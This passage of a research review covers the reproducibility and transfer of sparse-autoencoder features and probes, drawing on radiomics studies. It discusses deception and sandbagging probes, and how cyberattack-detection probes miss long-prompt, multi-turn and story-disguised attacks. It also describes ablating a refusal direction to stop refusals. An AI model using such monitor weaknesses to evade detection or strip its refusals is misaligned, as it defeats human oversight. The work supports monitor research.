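If this is right, features in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

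The atomic theory also predicts that a general concept that splits up in a medium-sized SAE should return in a very large one. Dorrell instead expects latents to keep getting narrower as the dictionary grows. The experiments support the atomic theory so far, because both general and specific concepts were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries. But those SAEs also had more active latents per input. When smaller SAEs were allowed the same number, the general latent for words starting with "a" no longer disappeared at medium sizes. Some splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active latents per input (k), which a developer can correct.

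None of this proves that atoms exist, because a bias that affects SAEs of every size would also produce directions that persist from one size to the next.

A high average similarity does not guarantee that a particular feature will be recovered after retraining. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) derives certificates for how far a dictionary can change before the verdict "this feature was recovered" might flip. The certificates were never wrong in tests on toy models and small synthetic dictionaries, but they only help with small changes. They gave no useful guarantee for any feature when comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds. Across three seeds, 55 percent of the true features switched between "recovered" and "not recovered" at the standard threshold, while the average cosine similarity between true features and their best matches moved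 by at most 0.0054.

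## Is a reproducible feature also a useful one?

The usual advice in radiomics is to discard features that are not reproducible before building a model. *Reproducible Radiomics Features from Multi‐MRI‐Scanner Test–Retest‐Study* (Wennmann, Rotkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites several expert recommendations to do this. In tests, following the advice improved some models but not others, and sometimes removed useful features. A feature can also be highly reproducible only because it tracks tumour volume, as some did in the study by Jha and colleagues.

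### Why discard unstable features?

The argument for removing features that change from one scanner to the next is that they contain noise, and that a model trained at one hospital learns some of that noise as if it were signal, so it does worse at other hospitals. Removing these features should therefore help the model transfer.

Noise probably hurts transfer. With thousands of features and a few hundred patients, some features will match the outcome by chance, and Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving radiomic model reliability using robust features from perturbations for head-and-neck carcinoma* that unstable features are especially likely to do so.

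But it doesn't follow that removing noisy features helps, because a noisy feature may also contain information about the disease. If the noise is unrelated to the outcome, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √ICC

Suppose an unstable feature has an ICC of 0.36 and would have a correlation of 0.5 with survival if measured perfectly. Its observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.3. This is stronger than the correlation of a perfectly stable feature at 0.2, yet any common ICC cut-off would discard the unstable feature and keep the stable one.

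### Tests on new patients

Wennmann and colleagues tested the advice on patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow, or an early stage of it. Their models estimated the percentage of plasma cells in the marrow from an MRI scan of the pelvis, and a biopsy gave the true figure. They trained the models on 117 scans from one centre and tested them on 42 more from the same centre and 143 from seven others.

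In an earlier study, the team rescanned patients on the same machine, with a different protocol and on two other machines. Of 258 features, 31 had an ICC of at least 0.8 in every comparison. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true percentages.

| Model | Same centre, all features | Same centre, 31 features | Other centres, all features | Other centres, 31 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
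| Linear regression | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Support vector model | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The support vector model improved a lot at the other centres, but only enough to match the random forest that used all the features. The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did worse after filtering. The drop from 0.44 to 0.33 was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so it is weak evidence that filtering harms random forests.

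The smaller number of features probably doesn't explain the drop. Wennmann and colleagues also used two standard methods that choose features for how well they predict the outcome, again keeping 31. Forests built on these features reached 0.42 and 0.41 at the other centres, though most of them described texture, and texture features had reproduced poorly. Wennmann and colleagues conclude that a useful feature needs a good balance of information and stability. However, with 143 scans, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.47, so the test can't reliably separate these forests.

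The models may have responded differently because of how they handle unfamiliar values. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight, so a value far outside the training range can produce a wildly wrong estimate. Its average error at the other centres was about 1,946 percentage points with all the features and 25 points after filtering, though the true value can't exceed 100. A random forest averages the outcomes of its training patients, so it can't make errors as large as 1,946 points, and filtering has less error to remove.

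How the team measured stability also mattered. The support vector model reached only 0.34 at the other centres when it used the 75 features that were stable between two scans on the same machine. Its average error was significantly larger than when it used the 31 features that had also passed the tests on other machines and protocols.

After filtering, all three models lost a smaller share of their performance when tested at centres other than the original one. Wennmann and colleagues count this as better generalisability, but the loss can also shrink because a model does worse at the original centre. The forest's loss fell from 40 to 22 percent only because its correlation at the original centre dropped from 0.73 to 0.43.

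Teng and colleagues found a similar effect in CT scans of 1,419 patients with head and neck cancer. They simulated repeat scans by shifting and rotating the images, adding noise and deforming the outlines. Five types of model then predicted whether the cancer would spread or return. When the models used only features with an ICC above 0.95, the average gap in AUROC between training and test patients fell from 0.21 to 0.12. But the gap shrank only because the AUROC on training patients fell from 0.78 to 0.69. On test patients it stayed at 0.57, not much better than guessing.

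Filtering made the models' predictions more consistent across the simulated scans, raising their ICC from 0.65 to 0.91. This is useful because a patient's predicted risk shouldn't depend on how they lay in the scanner, but the predictions were no more accurate on average.

In one of the four datasets, the strictest filter lowered the test AUROC for recurrence by about 0.10. Teng and colleagues attribute this to losing a texture feature that correlated with recurrence (p < 0.001) but had an ICC of only 0.36. The feature may be less useful than that correlation suggests, because they measured it across the whole dataset, including the test patients, and about five of their 5,486 features would reach p = 0.001 by chance.

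Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of a CT-based radiomic feature robustness databank for OPC patients*, built models to predict how long patients with throat cancer would live without the disease getting worse. Selecting repeatable features first improved the predictions in two outside groups of patients. They acknowledge that the result may be somewhat circular, because they used the same data to rate the features and to build the models.

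The gap in performance between training and outside patients was smallest with the loosest cut-off, an ICC of 0.5. All five features in that model were versions of energy, the sum of the squared brightness values inside the outline. Energy tends to grow with the number of voxels, so the model may have transferred well mainly because it measured tumour size.

*Phantom-based evaluation of radiomics feature stability for low-dose CT lung cancer screening* compares stable features with unstable ones. The researchers scanned a chest phantom containing eight artificial nodules on five scanners, then grouped the stable features and kept 13 that did not duplicate one another. On real scans from a screening programme, a model built on these 13 features distinguished malignant from benign nodules with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.945 for a model built on unstable features. For predicting which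 nodules would grow quickly, the two models scored 0.799 and 0.610 respectively.

These differences may partly reflect how the researchers chose the features. They fixed the 13 stable features before looking at any patient's outcome, but selected the unstable ones from about 1,700 candidates by how well they fitted the training patients. In the growth task, which had only about 100 training patients, the unstable model's AUROC fell by 0.367 between training and test. This suggests severe overfitting, which a shorter list of candidates might have reduced. All the patients came from one hospital's screening study, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to other hospitals. Comparing stable with unstable features also doesn't show whether a model using only the stable ones would outperform one using all the features.

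### Information spread across several features

Filters judge each feature separately, but a model combines them. Demircioğlu illustrates the difference with an analogy in which each house is a patient, each room is a feature, and the task is to tell whether there is an elephant in the house. If the elephant moves to another room between two inspections, the results for those two rooms change, but checking all the rooms together still shows that it is in the house.

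Suppose half the houses have an elephant, which is equally likely to be in any of three rooms at each inspection. A given room then contains an elephant in 1/6 of houses, which gives a variance of 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36. It contains one at both inspections in 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18 of houses, so the covariance is 1/18 − (1/6)² = 1/36. The average is the same both times, and therefore

CCC = (2 × 1/36) / (5/36 + 5/36) = 0.2

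Each of the three rooms would fail a reproducibility test, so a filter based on that test would remove them all from the model. But their total is the same at both inspections and always gives the right answer.

Demircioğlu also gives a medical version, in which each feature is the area of a tumour on one slice of a scan. If the patient moves slightly, all the areas may change, but their sum still gives a good estimate of the tumour's volume.

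These examples work because an elephant that leaves one room must enter another, so the errors cancel out. But a new scanner that brightens every image may push many features in the same direction, and adding them together would then increase the error.

Demircioğlu used four sets of tumour scans, with 70 to 238 patients each, to test whether unstable features are useful in practice. The models used 1,015 features from a slice 3 mm above the centre of the tumour, and a slice 3 mm below the centre substituted for a repeat scan. Demircioğlu trained separate models on all the features, on those above a CCC threshold and on those below it. The threshold ranged from 0.6 to 0.95, and at each value Demircioğlu randomly split the patients into training and test sets 100 times.

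Only the smallest dataset, of liver metastases, showed the pattern we would expect if the advice were right, with the reproducible features doing best and the others worst. For desmoid tumours, which grow in connective tissue, the non-reproducible features did better than the reproducible ones, particularly at a threshold of about 0.75. Demircioğlu describes a similar pattern for gastrointestinal tumours at thresholds up to about 0.92. In the gastrointestinal dataset and the fourth, of fatty tumours, using only reproducible features was no better than using all of them.

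This is good evidence that unstable features can contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the information was spread across features as in the elephant example. It is also weak evidence about new scanners. Two slices 6 mm apart show different parts of the tumour, so some features may have changed because the tissue was different. Demircioğlu also trained and tested each model on slices from the same position and the same dataset, so unstable features had little opportunity to worsen the models' predictions.

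### Stable because it measures size

A filter for stability can also keep features that don't measure what their names suggest. The best-known case is the Aerts signature, a set of four CT features for predicting survival in lung cancer and in head and neck cancer, which Aerts and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) describes how the signature's developers reduced 440 features to four. They chose one each for brightness, shape, texture and filtered texture, based on stability and on how well the feature predicted survival. They measured stability with repeat scans and repeated outlines of the same tumours.

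The signature seemed to transfer well. It had a C-index of 0.65 to 0.69 in three outside datasets, and later studies confirmed it in three more. The C-index is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first, so guessing would score 0.5.

In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), Welch, McIntosh and colleagues rebuilt the signature and tested it on scans in which they had randomly rearranged the voxels. This destroys the texture but leaves the outline of the tumour unchanged. On head and neck cancer, the C-index was 0.64 with the real scans, with the scrambled scans and with tumour volume alone. The team, which included Aerts, concluded that the signature was a stand-in for volume.

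Three of the four features were strongly correlated with volume. One of them, grey-level non-uniformity, was supposed to measure how varied the tumour's texture is. The software counts runs, which are rows of neighbouring voxels at the same brightness level. If rᵢ is the number of runs at level i and R is the total number of runs, the feature is

(Σ rᵢ²) / R = R × Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ = rᵢ / R is the share of runs at level i. A tumour with twice as many voxels and the same texture has about twice as many runs, so the value roughly doubles. In the reanalysis, the feature's correlation with volume was 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other.

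Putz and Fietkau report that Welch and colleagues also suspected that the selection procedure favoured features linked to volume. It may do so because the ICC is high when a feature varies much more between patients than between two doctors' outlines of the same tumour. A tumour 5 cm across has 125 times the volume of one 1 cm across, so any feature proportional to volume will tend to have a high ICC.

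The signature captured slightly more than tumour volume. Putz and Fietkau point out that the original study had already compared the signature with volume, and that adding the signature to volume raised the C-index by 0.01 to 0.03. Compactness, the shape feature, was only weakly correlated with volume and helped predict survival independently. Welch and colleagues also used different software and a different head and neck dataset. Even so, most of the signature's predictive power seems to have come from tumour size, which doctors can measure without radiomics.

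The same problem may affect the screening study. Five of its 13 stable features measure energy or non-uniformity, and larger lung nodules are more likely to be malignant. Welch and colleagues recommend testing whether radiomic features improve on accepted clinical factors. For the screening study, that would mean comparing its model with one that uses only nodule size.

### From image features to latents

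These results come from radiomics, and applying them to SAE latents is an inference. One step of the original argument doesn't apply to changes of seed, because a frozen latent has no rescan noise. Discarding latents that other runs don't find would therefore not make a monitor's readings steadier. A better reason to discard them would be that a latent found by only one run is more likely to reflect chance, and so may be less reliable on new text.

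The elephant example carries over better, because a score can survive a change of dictionary even if no single latent does. Suppose a probe computes w·x, leaving out its constant offset, and an SAE rebuilds the activation x as x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c, where zⱼ is the value of latent j and dⱼ its decoder vector. Then

w·x̂ = Σ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·c

Any dictionary can therefore approximate the probe's score by giving each latent the weight w·dⱼ. The error is w·(x − x̂), which is small if the SAE accurately reconstructs the part of the activation that the probe uses. A monitor that combines many latents could in principle work with a new dictionary after its weights are recalculated, but a monitor based on a single latent needs the new dictionary to contain a close match for that latent.

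Masking the unstable latents did relatively little damage in the GPT-2 experiments, so they may not all be valuable. But a latent that matters little for reconstruction and next-token prediction could still help detect a rare kind of request.

A latent or probe could also be stable for the same reason as the Aerts signature. For example, a probe for violent requests could keep the same direction across many training sets because it mostly detects the word "kill".

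Developers could adapt both of the controls that Welch and colleagues used. Instead of scrambling voxels, they could shuffle the words in each prompt and see whether the AUROC falls. Shuffled text may produce unusual activations, however, so a fall wouldn't prove that the probe detects the request's meaning. Instead of comparing a signature with tumour volume, they could compare the probe with a simple classifier trained on word counts alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe on new prompts, including harmless ones that contain violent words, there is little evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

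## Do features found on one kind of data work on another?

Features found on one kind of data often work only partly on another, even when the model stays frozen. The texts used to train an SAE or a probe determine which features it finds, so a concept that is rare in those texts may get no latent. A feature that works well on those texts may respond differently to new ones.

### Why web text can miss refusal

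Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's activations largely controls this behaviour. This "refusal direction" is the mean activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the mean at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. Researchers therefore know that the model uses this concept, and they can check whether an SAE has found it.

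Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran this check on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the refusal direction from a small number of latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it better than the chat SAE did with one.

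The chat SAE's most important latent for refusal was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. Removing this latent's direction from the model prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction. In the Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general and was often active on words like "bomb".

The usual reconstruction score barely reflected this problem. On chat data, the Pile SAE still explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 81 percent for the chat SAE.

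Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to be worth a latent. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and each one lowers the average error by roughly the share of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by the error it removes each time. Suppose a latent for harmful words is active on one token in 10,000 and removes 2 units of error, for an average gain of 0.0002. A latent for the end of a harmful request removes 20 units, but in web text it is active on only one token in 10 million, so its average gain is a hundred times smaller. In chat logs where such requests end once every 10,000 tokens, the same latent gains 0.002, ten times as much as the latent for harmful words. (These numbers are invented.)

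The data used to train the SAE mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat data captured the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with data from the Pile. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may come from the random seed. But chat data gave better results with both versions of the model, so the seed probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

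### Dictionaries for one domain

If general text leaves out what a developer needs, the developer can train SAEs on text from the right domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At every level of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope, a set of general SAEs for the same models.

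The latents also covered different subjects. For example, the medical SAE had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while a Gemma Scope SAE had latents for the words "often" and "get". O'Neill and colleagues report that explanations of the medical latents predicted activation more accurately than those of the general latents.

About 94 percent of the training examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the dictionary may work much less well on hospital notes. It was also trained on only about 50 million tokens, so its features may differ a lot from one training run to another. Ghosh and colleagues found that features become more reproducible as training data grows.

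Training a separate dictionary for every domain is expensive, and latents from different dictionaries don't correspond to one another. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, instead keep the general SAE frozen and train a small second SAE on its errors:

e = x − x̂

x ≈ x̂ + ê

Here x̂ is the general SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, and ê is the second SAE's estimate of the error e on text from the new domain. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active per token. These are the shares of variance explained for Qwen 2.5 7B:

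| Text | General SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |

On general text, the share stayed at about 72 percent. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on UN debates instead raised the share on the debates to 85 percent but lowered it on general text from 72 to 52 percent.

Adding a second SAE is therefore safer for anyone who already relies on the old latents. The weights of those latents don't change, so a monitor built on one of them gives exactly the same readings as before, whereas fine-tuning can change what every latent responds to. However, neither method guarantees a latent for a particular concept, and the refusal experiment shows that explained variance may be a poor guide to whether one exists.

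### The same latent on new inputs

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents for an abstract concept keep working when the inputs change. The concept was answerability, or whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They searched a Gemma 2 SAE with about 131,000 latents for those that best detected answerability, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets: similar passages, yes/no questions, equations that may contain an unknown variable, and questions about the age of people who may not be famous.

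On SQuAD, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for linear probes and 0.5 for guessing. On the other datasets, their accuracy ranged from near chance to better than the probe's. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on the similar passages, and some did considerably better than it on the questions about celebrities. The latents did badly on the yes/no questions.

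The search seems to be part of the problem. At an earlier layer, the SAE had good latents for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD selected different ones. Combining several of the selected latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single latent.

This doesn't mean that the SAE contained a general answerability latent that a better search would find. A latent that does well on the celebrity questions may only respond to famous names. Researchers who choose latents from 131,000 candidates by their scores on the new dataset will also pick some that scored well by luck.

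Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on Gemma 2 9B. They built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. For eight tasks, they tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data, while keeping the question the same. Three test sets changed the language of the text, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logic. The SAE probes often did worse on these sets than logistic regression on the raw activations.

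One possible reason was that the probes included irrelevant latents. For three tasks with poor results, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they concluded that the third task needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of inputs.

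The relevant latents themselves were the bigger problem. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 after the texts were translated into French. The latent was less active on the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English, and it was not active at all on the French phrase.

These scores are easier to interpret if we treat the latent as simply on or off. If it is on for a share t of the positive examples and a share f of the negative ones, then

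AUROC = 0.5 + (t − f) / 2

If the latent has no false activations, a score of 0.99 means it activates on 98 percent of the positive examples, and a score of 0.64 means it activates on 28 percent. The latent still does exactly what it did before, but that is no longer enough for the task, as with the law firm's citation latent in Luxembourg.

### Where SAE features helped

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) had better results using SAE features to detect toxic text in several languages. They added up each latent's values over the whole text, converted the totals to zeros and ones, and trained a classifier on the entire dictionary of latents. It scored 0.85 to 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. A probe on raw activations scored 0.80 to 0.85, and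 a classifier trained on a small selection of latents scored 0.75 to 0.80.

Classifiers trained on English still had F1 scores 15 to 20 percent lower in other languages than classifiers trained in those languages. The SAE features were useful but did not remove the effect of the domain shift.

The better results may come partly from using more latents. If one latent is active only in English, a classifier that uses the full dictionary may be able to rely on others that respond to the same meaning in several languages. Gallifant and colleagues also think that using all the latents preserves more of the signal.

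The comparison also favoured the SAE because its features came from every token in the text, while the probe on raw activations used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the other probes on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used only the last token. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6 percent, but this fell to 8.7 percent once the other probes could too. Much of the apparent advantage of SAE features can therefore come from using more of the text.

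Results for image models are also mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They then trained some classifiers on the SAE latents and others on the model's raw output. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly.

| Test images | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, raw | CLIP, SAE |
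|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photos | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Difficult photos | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Art and cartoons | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalisation, but the SAE helped in only five of the eight comparisons on changed images. With a third model, ResNet, it did worse on all four changed sets. The large drop for DINOv2 on art and cartoons could mean that an SAE trained on photographs lacks latents for them, but then it should also have done worse on sketches, where it did slightly better.

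### Cues that hold only in the training data

A probe on raw activations can't fail because of a missing latent, but it can still fail on new inputs. The usual explanation is that it relies on a cue that happens to go with the label in its training set. Kantamneni and colleagues found a simple case in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One latent, active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, reached an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Ordinary logistic regression had also learned to respond to punctuation.

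An invented example shows how much damage such a cue can do. Suppose a probe for deception can use two independent components of the activation, both with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The first reflects deception, and its mean is 1 higher for deceptive answers. The second reflects a cue, such as a certain writing style, and its mean is 3 higher for deceptive answers in the training set. If the values follow bell curves, the best linear probe weights the components in proportion to these gaps:

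score = 1 × deception + 3 × cue

The mean scores of the two classes then differ by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and the standard deviation within each class is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. This gives the following AUROCs:

| Cue in the test data | Probe using both | Probe using deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated to the label | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 1 lower for deceptive answers | 0.33 | 0.76 |

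A test set drawn at random from the same data contains the same cue, so the probe that uses both components looks far better. To see that the other probe is more reliable, we need to test both on data from another domain, where the cue no longer predicts the label.

Real deception probes show a similar gap. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, gave it the same factual statement to say in both cases, and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. On ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers, the standard version of this probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained on the datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

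The difference may overstate how much the transferred probe misses, since a probe trained and tested on one dataset can also benefit from that dataset's cues. But on one dataset, where the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374, rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A reversed cue would explain this, as in the last row of the table, but a missing signal alone would not.

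Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the way of choosing tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, and the factual statements explained 2.5 percent. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, they explained 71.0 and 4.5 percent. So the contrast between the two classes mattered far more than the topic of the training text. But these shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the statements were all simple facts.

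Choosing a different instruction pair helped, but no pair worked everywhere. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the score of 0.374 to 0.697. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, had a mean AUROC of 0.721 over the ten datasets. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the probes were picked using the test results. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it. This is sensible for known threats, but it offers little protection against a kind of deception nobody has anticipated.

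### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Some failures on new inputs come from how a monitor combines its readings. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests, then tested them on prompts that contained a harmful request among huge amounts of ordinary code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. The request alone averages 5, but inside 900,000 tokens of code the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe reduces this problem by learning to weight some tokens more than others, but the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so a large amount of code can still dilute the request.

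Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents dilution but causes false alarms, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the figure would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000, or about 59 percent.

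The real probes failed in both ways:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

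The fourth probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This makes a single odd token less likely to trigger it and keeps a long prompt from diluting a harmful passage. The probe was trained only on short prompts but caught 97 percent of the long attacks, so what it had learned about harmful requests carried over well. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

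Other changes in the inputs remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier instead, missed 14 and 21 percent respectively. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs a suitable design and varied training data.

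### Looking for directions that transfer

If a probe fails because it mixes a general signal with local cues, restricting it to the right part of activation space should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and applied them to three other datasets. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on a dataset about reporting insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

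They then described the role-playing activations by their 100 largest principal components and searched for a small subset that transferred well. They chose the components using labelled examples from the new dataset, but trained the probe only on the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose by more than 0.2 on both datasets, close to that of a probe trained directly on the new data. The activations evidently contained a signal that transferred, but the ordinary probe had failed to isolate it. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set.

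A developer working in an unfamiliar domain has no labels for such a search. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from its most extreme role-playing examples and rate how general the contrast seemed. A probe using only the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading, which closed 78 percent of the gap to the best subset. On sandbagging, it scored 0.662 and closed 25 percent of the gap. The method can help, but these results come from one model and one source dataset.

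Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the subspace before looking at the labelled datasets. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They did the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with characters such as a flatterer and a critic. They then averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions in which these averages differed. Probes limited to the first three directions transferred better than probes on raw activations between most pairs of the ten datasets.

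These probes sometimes did worse on the dataset they had been trained on. The invented example predicts this loss, because a probe that stops using a cue specific to its training dataset also loses the accuracy that cue provided there. Some of the individual comparisons are very uncertain, however. The smallest test set had only 22 examples, so an AUROC of 0.7 on it would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

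## Do features survive fine-tuning?

In the experiments so far, the language model stayed frozen while the SAE, the probe or the text changed. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Training a new SAE after every update takes a lot of compute, but an SAE trained before the update can usually still reconstruct the updated model's activations fairly well, though it often uses different latents to do so. Researchers disagree about whether this means the model has learned new features or is using its old ones in new places.

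### An old dictionary on a new model

The basic experiment is to train an SAE on a base model, freeze it, and measure how well it reconstructs activations from the fine-tuned model. A second SAE, trained on the fine-tuned model, shows how well an SAE can reconstruct those activations.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs trained on base models usually transfer to chat models, and *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. On Mistral 7B, a base SAE explained 68 percent of the variance in the base model's activations and 61 percent in the chat model's, compared with 69 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. These figures exclude extremely large activations, fewer than 1 percent of the total, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, probably because chat training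 had changed that model's weights unusually much.

Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, at about 35, 55 and 75 percent of each model's depth. Running the base models on chat conversations instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Running the chat models on chat conversations too added another 2 to 3 percent. More than half of the increase therefore came from the change of text, the domain shift discussed in the previous section.

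The base SAEs did about 9 percent worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The true gap may be wider, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. The Qwen models lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

### Old features in new contexts?

The simplest explanation for this transfer is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text. The two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer.

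On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active for either model were active for both. Each model had 100 active latents per activation, so the two shared about 18 to 67 of them.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features are active, and adds few new ones. For example, a feature that used to be active on apologies in letters might become active at the end of a harmful request.

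A low overlap could also mean that the SAE no longer fits the model on these tokens. Galichin and colleagues address this with a second measure:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Here x̂_chat is the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. This is a fairly easy test, because it used tokens chosen for having base and chat activations that were far apart. For example, two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so an SAE with a squared error of 0.2 would score 0.5 without being especially accurate.

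The bigger problem is that a frozen SAE can't add a latent for a new feature. If fine-tuning creates a concept whose direction lies halfway between two perpendicular decoder vectors, the SAE will represent it with the two corresponding latents, each at 0.71 of the concept's strength. This looks the same as two old features being active together in a new context. If the new direction is far from every decoder vector, most of it goes into the reconstruction error, which a count of active latents doesn't include.

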